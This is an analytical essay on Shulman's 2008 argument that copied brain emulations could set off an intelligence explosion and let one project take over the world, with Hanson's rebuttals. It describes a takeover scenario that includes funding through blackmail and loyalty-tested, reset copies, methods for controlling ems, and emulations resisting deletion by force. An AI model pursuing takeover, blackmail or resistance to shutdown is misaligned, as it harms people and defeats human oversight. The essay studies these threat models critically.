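# Carl Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and Robin Hanson's replies

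## What scenario was Shulman answering?

Carl Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" is a short blog post about what might follow the invention of whole-brain emulation. He published it on 22 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were then writing. A whole-brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Shulman argued that the first project able to run ems cheaply could set copies of its own researchers to work on making ems cheaper still. The result could be an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machine researchers keep making better machine researchers.

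Shulman wrote as a guest in a longer debate between Hanson, of George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Through November and December 2008, the two argued over how likely a "hard takeoff", or "foom", was. In this scenario, machine capability rises from roughly human level to far above it so fast that the rest of the world has little time to respond. The institute published the posts in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

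In a post of 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, would more likely than not arrive within a century, and could come either from programmers writing it directly or from emulating real brains. Hanson guessed that emulation would come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-written AI. They disagreed mainly over whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

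Hanson's doubt came from the economics of innovation. He had opened the debate with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that keeps its tools to itself, uses them to improve one another, and plans to dominate most industries when it emerges. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart saw early that computer tools could be used to improve each other, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't change the researchers' brains, and that brains do most of the work in research. Ems are relevant to that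 reply because an em's brain is software.

### What an em is

Hanson pointed readers to *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for the technology. It describes scanning a brain's structure in detail and building software so faithful to it that, on suitable hardware, it would behave in essentially the same way as the original. Engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change state from moment to moment. They could build a working mind without understanding how it produces thought, so they might begin by modelling a great deal of biological detail that thinking does not require.

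A project that has one em can copy it. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson supposed that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Each copy has the original's skills, so a firm could train a few ems intensely and then duplicate the best.

The project can also run an em faster than a human brain, if it has enough hardware. At a thousandfold speedup, a figure Shulman uses, an em would live through a year in just under nine hours.

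Finally, the project can save an em's state, so if an experimental change leaves the em confused or deranged, the engineers can restore the saved version and try something else. Yudkowsky called such experiments completely unethical. Hanson answered that an em might volunteer for them, or that researchers might run them on ems of themselves.

None of this makes an em smarter than the person it was copied from. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that ems are "just people in silicon instead of carbon".

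### "Emulations Go Foom"

Hanson's post of that name, chapter 15 of the book, carries the same date as Shulman's. In it he described the AI scenario he said he understood best, and assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence was around. (He wrote "bots" in the post and suggested "ems" in the comments.)

In Hanson's scenario, a brain emulation that costs more than any human worker has little direct value, but the exclusive right to make one for less than most human wages is worth many trillions of dollars. He thought society might therefore gain from spending a trillion dollars on a project with a 1% chance of success. Success would have to be worth over $100 trillion, about two years of world output at the time. But he thought no group able to direct a trillion dollars would believe in the project, because "smart-looking idiots" make too many wild claims. If the project cost a billion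 dollars, investors with a 1% chance of success would profit on average as long as the winner could expect to keep more than $100 billion, and Hanson expected dozens of groups to try.

Most of these projects fail. Few investors tolerate a decade of losses, and later entrants learn from the failures what not to attempt. The projects aim first for as much fidelity as they can afford, and eventually one of them produces an em that is clearly sane and cooperative, though not necessarily useful yet. James Miller, the debate's other guest author, imagined the first em running on hardware worth billions, rented at off-peak hours, and taking perhaps ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

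The leader's main task is now to make the em cheaper. Its engineers try many shortcuts in the software, checking that the em stays sane. Hanson expected them to find "several orders of magnitude" of savings easily, after which progress would quickly get harder. Three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, would cut the running cost of an em from $30 million a year to $30,000, for example. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding the brain's software well enough to write a new AI from scratch. Hanson replied that he was measuring savings relative to the first em, which would probably copy the brain in more detail than necessary. Shulman did not contest the estimate, and his own argument depends on something like it.

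Sales begin when an em costs substantially less than the wages of some profession whose members the project can scan. Hanson adjusts for speed, since an em that thinks ten times as fast as a person can do the work of ten people and is worth buying at any price below ten salaries. Selling ems raises the risk that rivals learn how they work, but he thinks the revenue would be too large to resist. But the market would take months or years to absorb them, because regulators have to approve ems, sellers have to learn how to sell them, and customers have to accept them and rearrange their businesses.

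The leading team would not necessarily stay ahead. One team might build the first good brain emulation, another might sell the first affordable one, and a third might be the first to cut costs sharply. Hanson thought the outcome would depend on thousands of small details of innovation and production, and on relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators.

After that, ems spread through the economy. Some groups reorganise em minds, others build what teams of fast ems need to work together, and owners put the fastest ems on the most valuable jobs, including improving ems and the chips they run on. So Hanson's own scenario includes ems improving ems, but many competing owners do this at once, after ems have reached the market, and the whole world economy speeds up with them.

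In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson noted that world output had doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and that the last two transitions had sped up growth by factors of roughly 250 and 60. He wrote that another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, although dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

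### Why Hanson expected no takeover

Hanson wrote that, without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, it was hard to see how the leader could get far enough ahead to "take over the world". He could not imagine many different routes to emulation, so he thought rivals would probably be on much the same path already. He also thought news of a success, even a very expensive one, would attract enormous investment. He concluded that the leader was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead.

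Hanson gave no calculation for the one-year gap, and how much a year matters depends on how fast the leader can grow. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, being a year behind means being about 5% smaller. If one project could double its output every month on its own, a rival starting a year later would trail by a factor of about 4,000. Hanson was estimating the gap at the time of the first working em, before any such growth begins, and he expected that growth to be shared.

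It would be shared partly because information leaks. Some teams would lead, but rivals would learn enough about their progress to limit those leads. Hanson meant leaks of design knowledge. He did not expect ems themselves to be easy to steal, and in the magazine article he presumed that strong security would prevent bootleg copies.

Hanson still expected the winners to do extremely well. A leading firm might make trillions, far more than Bill Gates had, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. He relied on self-interest to restrain them, saying it had always discouraged the rich and powerful from "capricious devastation". Shulman disputed both Hanson's claim about leaks and his claim that self-interest would restrain the winners.

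Behind all this stood a historical pattern that Hanson had set out in June 2008. In *History of Transition Inequality* he looked at how much the pioneers of each new way of growing had gained over everyone else. When multicellular organisms appeared, a probably tiny first lineage soon came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. The book includes a summary of the debate by Kaj Sotala, who gives Hanson's later cases:

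- All living humans descend from at most a few thousand individuals of the lineage that gained the key brain innovations.
- Where farmers moved into Europe, Africa and Bali, the invaders contributed about 20–50% of the later population. The locals supplied the rest, having copied the new techniques fast enough to survive.
- Western Europe held about 18% of the world's people in 1500, before it industrialised, and Hanson doubted that more than half of people today descend from them. He put the gain in descendants at less than 2.5 times, and granted that the gain in income was larger.

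In *Outside View of Singularity*, also from June 2008, Hanson offered three reasons for the decline. First, a lineage with an advantage outbreeds others over many generations. With each transition, fewer generations have fitted into the time the population or economy takes to double, so pioneers have had less chance to outbreed others before the others caught up. Second, people can share what they know. A hunter could learn farming by watching a farmer, while a chimpanzee could not pick up a human brain innovation. Third, economies have come to depend on one another over larger areas. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal on everyone else. Hanson inferred that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

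The pattern is suggestive, but it is a weak basis for a forecast about ems because it consists of four cases, which Hanson measured in different units. The breeding argument also supports the opposite conclusion once a project can copy a worker as easily as a file, because many generations then fit into one doubling. Hanson admitted that this argument was sensitive to generation times and put more weight on his other two. Of those, the sharing of knowledge matters most for Shulman's case, but a reader commenting under the June post objected that a firm can hide its methods by keeping its code on its own server, while farmers and factory owners could hardly hide theirs.

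### What Shulman took over and what he added

Shulman's post starts from Hanson's own assumptions, with a billion-dollar project that employs perhaps thousands of researchers, and quotes Hanson's paragraphs on cutting corners and on the start of sales. If the project can run an em for much less than the em can earn in wages, and has scanned some of its own engineers, then another copy of an engineer is cheaper than another employee. The copy already knows the project's design and can study whatever else it needs at high speed. Further progress is then limited by how much computing hardware the project can get, and no longer by the supply of experts. Hanson had the project take its ems to market at this stage, but Shulman has it keep them to do research, and he uses a small growth model to ask how fast they would improve.

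Shulman concludes in the post that an intelligence explosion is plausible. He ends its summary by saying that a project "could plausibly obtain the hardware required", either through nationalisation by a government or through its own efforts. He does not go as far as saying that such a project would control the world.

Shulman made that claim in comments under "Emulations Go Foom", where he described a national project whose ems improve themselves and then extend their control over the planet, creating a "global singleton". Singleton is Bostrom's word for a world order, good or bad, with one decision-making body at the top. Writers after the debate would say that such a project had a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. The book prints only a selection of these comments, mostly by the debaters themselves, with links to the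 original pages. It includes some of Yudkowsky's replies to readers but omits the comments he was answering.

Shulman published a second post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", the next day. In Hanson's economy, ems that fall behind newer and more productive ones can no longer pay for the hardware they run on, and their owners shut them down. Shulman argued that humans could keep their wealth in such a world only if whole lineages of ems regularly submitted to being shut down. He wrote that anyone with that much control over ems could also use an obedient em population to create a global singleton.

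## Could copied researchers set off runaway improvement?

Once Shulman's project could copy its own engineers for less than it cost to hire new ones, only hardware would limit the size of its research staff. He expected the staff to grow very large, since at that price a large share of a country's server farms could run many millions of ems at human speed. The project had already been making progress with only thousands of human staff, many of them less able than the people it would choose to copy. Shulman inferred that the new workforce would multiply the efficiency of em software, giving the project the equivalent of "tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns", who could improve the software again.

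### The growth model

Shulman described this loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving em design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project can use. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Multiplying h by e gives the number of researchers at work, and each of them adds one researcher-year to the stock every year:

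ds/dt = h · e

Shulman holds hardware fixed in the short run. Efficiency (e) depends on the stock of knowledge (s), but he does not say how. A simple assumption is that e is proportional to s^β, where β is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If β is 0.5, for example, the project has to quadruple its total effort to double its efficiency.

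If β is below 1, the workforce less than doubles each time the stock of knowledge doubles, so the next doubling takes longer. Efficiency keeps rising, but by a shrinking percentage each year. If β is exactly 1, the workforce doubles whenever the stock does, and efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If β is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Those times add up to a finite total, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date.

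The numbers here are illustrative because Shulman attached none to the model. In this example, a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years and then runs ems for a year on hardware that could support either 10,000 or 10 million of them at the starting efficiency.

| β | Efficiency after a year, starting with 10,000 ems | Starting with 10 million ems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times the starting level | 2.1 times |
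| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 501 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times, doubling about every eight months | doubles about every six hours |
| 1.2 | 3.8 times, and infinite after five years | infinite after about 44 hours |

With β at 0.1, even 10 million ems need about seven months to double efficiency once and would need roughly 290 years to double it again, so improvement soon nearly stops. With β at 0.5, the first doubling takes 17.5 hours and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Even with this slowdown, the same hardware is running 5 billion ems by the end of the year, which can look like an explosion to everyone outside the project.

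Hardware affects only how fast this happens. A project with a thousand times the hardware reaches in one year the point that the smaller project would reach in a thousand. Shulman wrote that steady doubling requires "a very specific function of s", and a different function for each value of h. That is true only if the doubling time is fixed in advance, say at one month. If the doubling time can be any constant, β = 1 produces steady doubling at every value of h, and ten times the hardware makes the doublings ten times as frequent. When β is below 1, no amount of hardware can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

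Shulman also claimed that diminishing returns might cancel out each software gain when the hardware base is small, while positive feedback would dominate when the base is large. His equation doesn't show this, because a 10% gain in efficiency adds 10% to the effective workforce whatever its size. The claim holds once the human staff are included. If 10,000 people work alongside 1,000 ems, doubling the ems' efficiency raises the total effective workforce from 11,000 to 12,000, or about 9%. If they work alongside 10 million ems, it almost doubles the total. So more hardware can make the feedback strong, but β determines whether it lasts.

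Shulman was optimistic about returns because he thought the human researchers would have made ems affordable by improving the software, and so would still be improving it at a substantial rate. In the example, 10,000 people working for a year would double the stock of knowledge. That would raise efficiency by 7% if β were 0.1 and by 41% if it were 0.5, so the project's recent pace would be some evidence about β. This evidence would be weaker if Hanson was right that the easy savings come first, because β would then be falling just as the ems took over.

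### What the equation leaves out

In the example, 10 million ems do as many researcher-years of work in about nine hours as the project had done in its whole history. The equation treats those nine hours as equal to all the years before them. This is hard to believe, because some research has to happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

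Trammell argues that only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or growth may settle at a higher but steady rate. Copies have an advantage here because they start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr, which is a difficulty for a plan that relies on millions of copies of a few good engineers.

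Ems could avoid part of the sequencing problem by running faster. With roughly the same hardware, a project could run 10,000 ems at a thousand times normal speed instead of 10 million at normal speed, if its chips were fast enough. Any chain of thought would then take a thousandth of the time, but equipment that runs at a fixed speed would still take as long as before.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) studies models in which, as in Shulman's, the amount of machine labour equals computing power multiplied by efficiency. Ord traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He shows that efficiency can become infinite in finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If a project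 always needed at least a day to test a new version of its ems and put it to work, the infinities in the last row of the table would disappear, even if the improvements kept getting larger.

Efficiency must also have an upper limit, since a brain emulation has to do some minimum amount of computation. If the project could cut the computation each em needs by at most a factor of 1,000, 10 million ems could become 10 billion and would then stop multiplying. With β above 1 that might take only days, so the curve could fit well for just a short time and still cover most of the change that matters.

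### Opportunity cost and "wholesale" ems

Hanson replied under the post that the argument "represents a basic economic confusion", though he did not dispute the equation. He argued that a product that sells for more than it costs brings in profit, but being rich does not necessarily make a firm better at finding new ways to get richer. A firm that is good at making ems may not be good at making cheaper ones, and anyone else with money can invest in research too.

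Yudkowsky objected that the ems would be doing the research, so whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost. Suppose an em engineer costs $30,000 a year to run and customers would pay $100,000 for its work. A project that keeps the em for its own research gives up that $100,000, which is also what a rival would pay to hire one. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its ems "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage compounds. Hanson replied that if buying wholesale from oneself were so valuable, firms would join large cooperatives to do it. He said real conglomerates usually suffer from poor internal pricing and tend to be more efficient when broken up.

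Hanson was right about wholesale prices only if rivals can hire the ems. Shulman was describing an earlier period, when one project has "sole knowledge" of how to make an em cheaply and everyone else has to hire people. At the prices above, a billion dollars pays for 10,000 human engineers or about 33,000 em engineers, and the gap widens as ems get cheaper. The $100,000 price is also doubtful, because offering 10 million engineers for hire would push their wages down, and Hanson expected the market to take months or years to accept ems. The project would therefore lose less than $100,000 in revenue for each copy it kept, even if it kept most of them.

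Hanson's point still leaves the question of why a firm would improve its design first when it could make a great deal of money by selling at once. Shulman answered that intellectual property rights are insecure, so a firm that sold its design would soon face competitors and lose most of its profit, whereas improving the design first would greatly increase the value of what it owned. Yudkowsky added that many information companies keep their source code private and sell products or services. This is a good answer to Hanson, although it also means that the firm could do both, renting out some em labour and spending the income on improving the rest. Hanson did not reply to these points there. He complained that every response drew a longer one, and asked Shulman for a concise summary he could answer.

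Miller objected to the idea that higher returns would give the leader a financial advantage. He imagined firm A, which has a cost-effective em design, and firm B, which would need a lot of time and capital to develop one. A can turn each dollar into more revenue than B can. But he argued that B can still raise all the money it wants if investors expect it to make a long-run economic profit, meaning a profit beyond what its resources could have earned elsewhere. Shulman replied that this works only if lenders expect to be repaid and the firm can approach them without prompting a government to seize its technology. If the borrower achieved an intelligence explosion, its creditors might be unable to enforce the debt in court.

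Shulman's answer largely misses Miller's point, since B has no secret design for a government to seize. Miller's own example contains a better answer, which is that B needs time as well as capital, and investors can supply only capital. Even with unlimited money, B has to recruit from a small pool of human experts while A copies the ones it has. Miller's objection works against the claim that the leader wins by becoming rich, but Shulman's argument does not depend on that claim.

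### Estimates from AI research

Nobody has built an em, so nobody has measured β for brain emulation. Economists have estimated a similar quantity for AI software, where better software also lets the same hardware do more research. The simplest method compares the growth rate of software efficiency with that of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which gives returns of about 1.

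Other estimates are close to that threshold or somewhat above it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The 90% intervals together run from about 0.4 to 3.2, and only one of the three lies wholly above 1, so the data leave the question largely open. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the central values, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns stayed the same and nothing else got in the way.

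The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower, with returns for efficiency of 1.07 and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and finds that an explosion needs fast enough progress in both. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The capability condition would not constrain ems, because a faithful copy of an engineer can do any thinking the engineer could do. In the illustrative project with 10 million ems, returns of 1.07 would make efficiency infinite in about five days. Returns of 0.45 would still raise it about 175-fold in a year. These figures push the equation too far to be a good guide to any real project, but they suggest that exactly where β falls relative to 1 matters less when the workforce jumps a thousandfold.

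Chan and colleagues estimate that such a jump is possible with AI. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). If a day of research work takes about 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than present systems.

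The existing estimates of returns may not measure the right kind of efficiency. Shulman's e is the number of researchers that a unit of hardware can run, but Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates use the computing power needed to train a model. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on more hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

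With current AI, the loop does not yet appear to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, added at least 15% to research effort. They estimate that each point has so far added about 9%, but this figure relies on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is probably an overestimate. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

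### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

Shulman saw hardware as the limit on how many researchers a project could run. Research also needs hardware for experiments, which the equation leaves out. The effect of adding researchers therefore depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. A larger workforce keeps speeding up progress if careful researchers can learn the same amount from fewer or smaller tests, but if every new idea needs a large test, the supply of tests caps the rate of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes one standard economic formula under which even an unlimited number of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, though that would still fit a year of progress into 12 days.

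In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, an intelligence explosion remains possible. If it is below 1, fixed computing power prevents one unless human researchers could have set it off without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

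Two versions of the model gave opposite results. The elasticity was 2.58 using raw computing power, but −0.10 using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. The second version reflects a plausible worry that findings from small AI models may not carry over to large ones, so that each useful experiment needs more computing power as the models grow.

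With only 27 observations, the data are not enough to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio could badly distort it. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues say more data are needed on whether experiments must grow with the largest models.

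The worry about ever larger experiments applies less to Shulman's project, because a human brain stays the same size and the main experiment is to run a modified em and see whether it still thinks properly. Software that halves the computing power needed to run an em also halves the computing power needed for that test. If the project gave half its hardware to researchers and half to tests, doubling efficiency would double the number of each it could run. The need for experiments would then slow the improvement loop without capping it. Work that better em software cannot reduce, such as scanning another brain or checking an em against living tissue, would be a harder limit.

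## Could the first project take control of the world?

Shulman's improvement loop needs a great deal of computing hardware, so the first project would have to get that hardware to turn its technical lead into political control. A government can give its own project a large share of the country's server farms. Shulman thought governments would also end up with any ems a private firm developed, because any state that learned of a cheap em would use its national security laws to take the technology.

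Shulman doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the issues would do anything else, and thought governments more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson seems to have replied, in a comment on Overcoming Bias that the book leaves out, that governments already let electronic technology develop with little regulation, so Shulman had to show that ems would have much stronger effects. Shulman had a good case, because the effects he listed, such as human wages falling below subsistence, came from Hanson's own forecast. But it is doubtful whether a president would understand them in time. Hanson expected people with trillion-dollar budgets to dismiss em projects as wild claims, though that would be harder once an em was working.

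Shulman called it absurd to suppose that a firm could continue undisturbed, but he described two ways it could get hardware if it did. Its ems could make music, computer games and books, and sell them through an existing company's website without saying who made them. They could also staff phone sex lines over the internet. Customers would have no access to the em software, so they couldn't steal it, and the ems' earnings above their running costs would pay for research.

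The other way was to approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who could lend time on server farms. The project could contact them anonymously and demonstrate an em's speed as proof that it had succeeded. At a thousandfold speedup, an em could write an essay that takes a person two hours in about seven seconds. (The test would prove little today, because language models write that fast.) Shulman wrote that the project might then promise a backer "the Moon", persuade the backer to share its aims, or resort to threats and blackmail.

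These secret routes look too small to fund enough ems. At the illustrative price of $30,000 a year per em, 10 million ems would cost $300 billion a year. Sales of $300 million, already a lot for an anonymous business, would pay for 10,000 ems for a year. In the growth example, a workforce that size improved em software only slowly. Unless returns to research are high or a backer owns an enormous server farm, the argument for a takeover depends on a state backing the project.

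### A state run by loyal copies

Shulman described such a state in a comment under "Emulations Go Foom". A leading nation builds ems in a secret programme like the Manhattan Project, and scans only people chosen for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It then tests the copies' loyalty, which it can do by inspecting their digital brains directly or by putting them through trials that destroy them. It regularly restarts copies from saved versions so that their values have little time to drift, and it has earlier versions check how new learning or modifications affect a copy's values.

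Some of these ems do research, some operate military robots and automated vehicles, and some watch the human population. Shulman thought the state would be safe from rebellion, and that a foreign attack would still mean nuclear war. After "a period of days" the ems rapidly build infrastructure and extend their control to the rest of the planet.

The final step has the least support. Other nuclear powers would still have their missiles, and Shulman did not explain how the ems would disarm them. He suggested elsewhere in the comments that automated nanotechnology factories might double their capacity in less than a week, but such factories were hypothetical. Without them, fast-thinking ems would have to wait for ordinary machines to make weapons. Yudkowsky imagined a state with a one-day lead becoming impossible to catch, but only if full-scale nanotechnology already existed.

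Hanson had expected self-interest to restrain the winners. Shulman answered that powerful groups often spare weaker ones because they can trade with them or tax them, but that this reason disappears when people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. Hanson took him to mean that a leading power would gain by killing everyone else. He said the comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible. James Miller, an economist, said he did, and gave the example of ten people on an island with limited food, any one of whom might live longest by killing the others.

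Shulman said Hanson had misread him. Shulman expected most winners to plan at first only to disarm everyone else, and to kill only as needed to stop others from developing similar capabilities. Shulman's point about trade holds for labour, but humans in Hanson's economy live on their investments, so they would still own assets that they could trade and that would be worth seizing.

### Leaks, twins and fanatics

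Hanson claimed only that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but a project could leak far more than early humans did and still keep a design secret for the months that matter here. Shulman noted that Google and the hedge fund Renaissance kept technical secrets at least that long. He added that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported communism, while its security against the Nazis worked better. If secrecy depends on whether the staff believe in the project, choosing loyal people to copy also reduces leaks.

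In the growth example, a few months of secrecy would usually help a project with 10,000 ems very little and one with 10 million a great deal. The dispute over leaks therefore depends partly on how much hardware the project has, which neither man mentioned when arguing about leaks.

Hanson next objected that copies would quarrel: "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He also thought it would take time to learn how to change human nature much. Research on twins gives his remark little support. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The identical twins cooperated more than the fraternal twins. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins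 and virtual twins*, identical twins aged 7 to 13 also agreed more than fraternal twins or unrelated siblings of the same age when they had to coordinate their answers without negotiating.

Games like these can't show whether millions of copies would stay united while they took over a country. But a new copy is closer to its original than any twin, because it shares the original's memories as well as its genes, and copies, unlike twins, can be reset. Hanson later moved some way towards Shulman's view. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects ems to trust their clans, meaning all the copies of one person, more than people now trust families or identical twins. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, partly because they could run faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies in positions of trust. He still expects there to be many clans, which form shifting coalitions.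 In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that firms and cities would avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

Hanson made a better objection after *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) returned to the idea of testing and resetting copies. He replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies adapt to different tasks and that there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind, so a project that keeps returning to a single version gives up a lot of innovation. This is a problem for the 2008 scenario, because its ems have to keep learning to set off an intelligence explosion. The project could reset a guard every evening and lose almost nothing, but resetting a researcher would throw away the day's work unless someone else could absorb it. The project would have to let its researchers change and rely on tests to catch disloyalty, and nobody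 knows how well such tests would work.

Hanson also doubted that anyone would choose fanatics. He thought profit-seeking firms would scan people who made sane ems and could earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He granted that a rich Stalin might run the kind of project Shulman described, and suggested that everyone agree to prevent it.

Shulman replied that the profit motive was "a big if". Even a chief executive would see that selling ems might soon upset the system in which profits had any value, and that ems who could act as a cartel would earn more. The executive might copy close friends and relatives and test their friendship after uploading. The project would not need a Stalin, because social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might do the same if they thought the likely alternative was uncontrolled competition, or someone worse getting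 there first. Their copies would also know what the alternative was, and could settle disagreements by vote and make one another accept the result. Such a project is more plausible than one run by fanatics, although people who all want to prevent a disaster can still disagree violently about how to do it.

### The Alices and the Bobs

In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman also argued that Hanson's own peaceful economy already required strong control over ems, because owners shut down those that fall behind. In that economy, owners copy ems until wages barely cover the rent on hardware. Ems on such wages can't afford to retrain, so investors pay to train one em and then copy it, and each new round of training puts another population of ems out of work.

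Shulman's example is a Google server farm with millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, who specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and ems named Bob, who know the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay their rent and know that Google will shortly delete them. Shulman asked whether they would accept deletion or use politics and violence to gain capital. Most other ems could expect the same fate before long, so the Alices would have many potential allies. He argued that the power to fight depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal ownership.

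This gave Hanson a dilemma. If owners can't make ems accept deletion, the ems will probably take the owners' wealth. If owners can, someone could use equally obedient ems to create a singleton.

Hanson answered the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He wrote that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted mass slavery, starvation, genocide and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and that the vast majority of those societies were not totalitarian. Ems might come to see deletion in a similar way. If they did not, an owner might have to promise them retirement, perhaps as immortals in a slow and cheap virtual reality, though cultures that could do without such promises would have an advantage. He also listed ways to prevent revolts among ems who were not slaves:

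- Build tracking devices into their hardware that can disable it when the owner wants it back.
- Introduce better versions slowly, so that rebels find it hard to agree on a moment to act.
- Avoid housing copies that will become obsolete together close to one another.
- Train each clan for several kinds of work, so that it survives when one skill loses its value.
- Choose ems that have never revolted, even in simulations of a revolt.
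- Let other copies of the same em own the hardware and do the shutting down.

The history is weaker evidence than Hanson suggested. The people who put up with such treatment generally faced rulers who were better armed and better organised. Ems would think faster than their human owners, outnumber them and do most of the work. Yudkowsky doubted that they would tolerate the arrangement for more than a week. Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan made a similar objection on Econlib (2016). Hanson had offered readers "a reasonable hope" but few guarantees, and Caplan answered that the em era would probably wipe humans out a year after it began.

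In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson added that an em could agree, before being copied, that each copy's life would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself. Selecting ems who accept such terms should be easier than producing total devotion to a group. A copy could still change its mind, so owners would need some way to enforce the agreement.

Shulman agreed that methods like Hanson's could work, and said his point was that they were powerful methods of control. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice leads to a totalitarian world. Both men treated the methods as a single package, but only some would help a would-be conqueror. Slow releases, scattered housing and mixed training would be a hindrance, because they keep ems from acting together as a conqueror needs them to. Simulated revolts and having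 copies police one another would directly help Shulman's state. The dilemma therefore leaves out the case where many rival owners each have enough control to shut down their own ems, but none has enough to rule the world. To exclude that case, Shulman also needed one owner to have a decisive lead.

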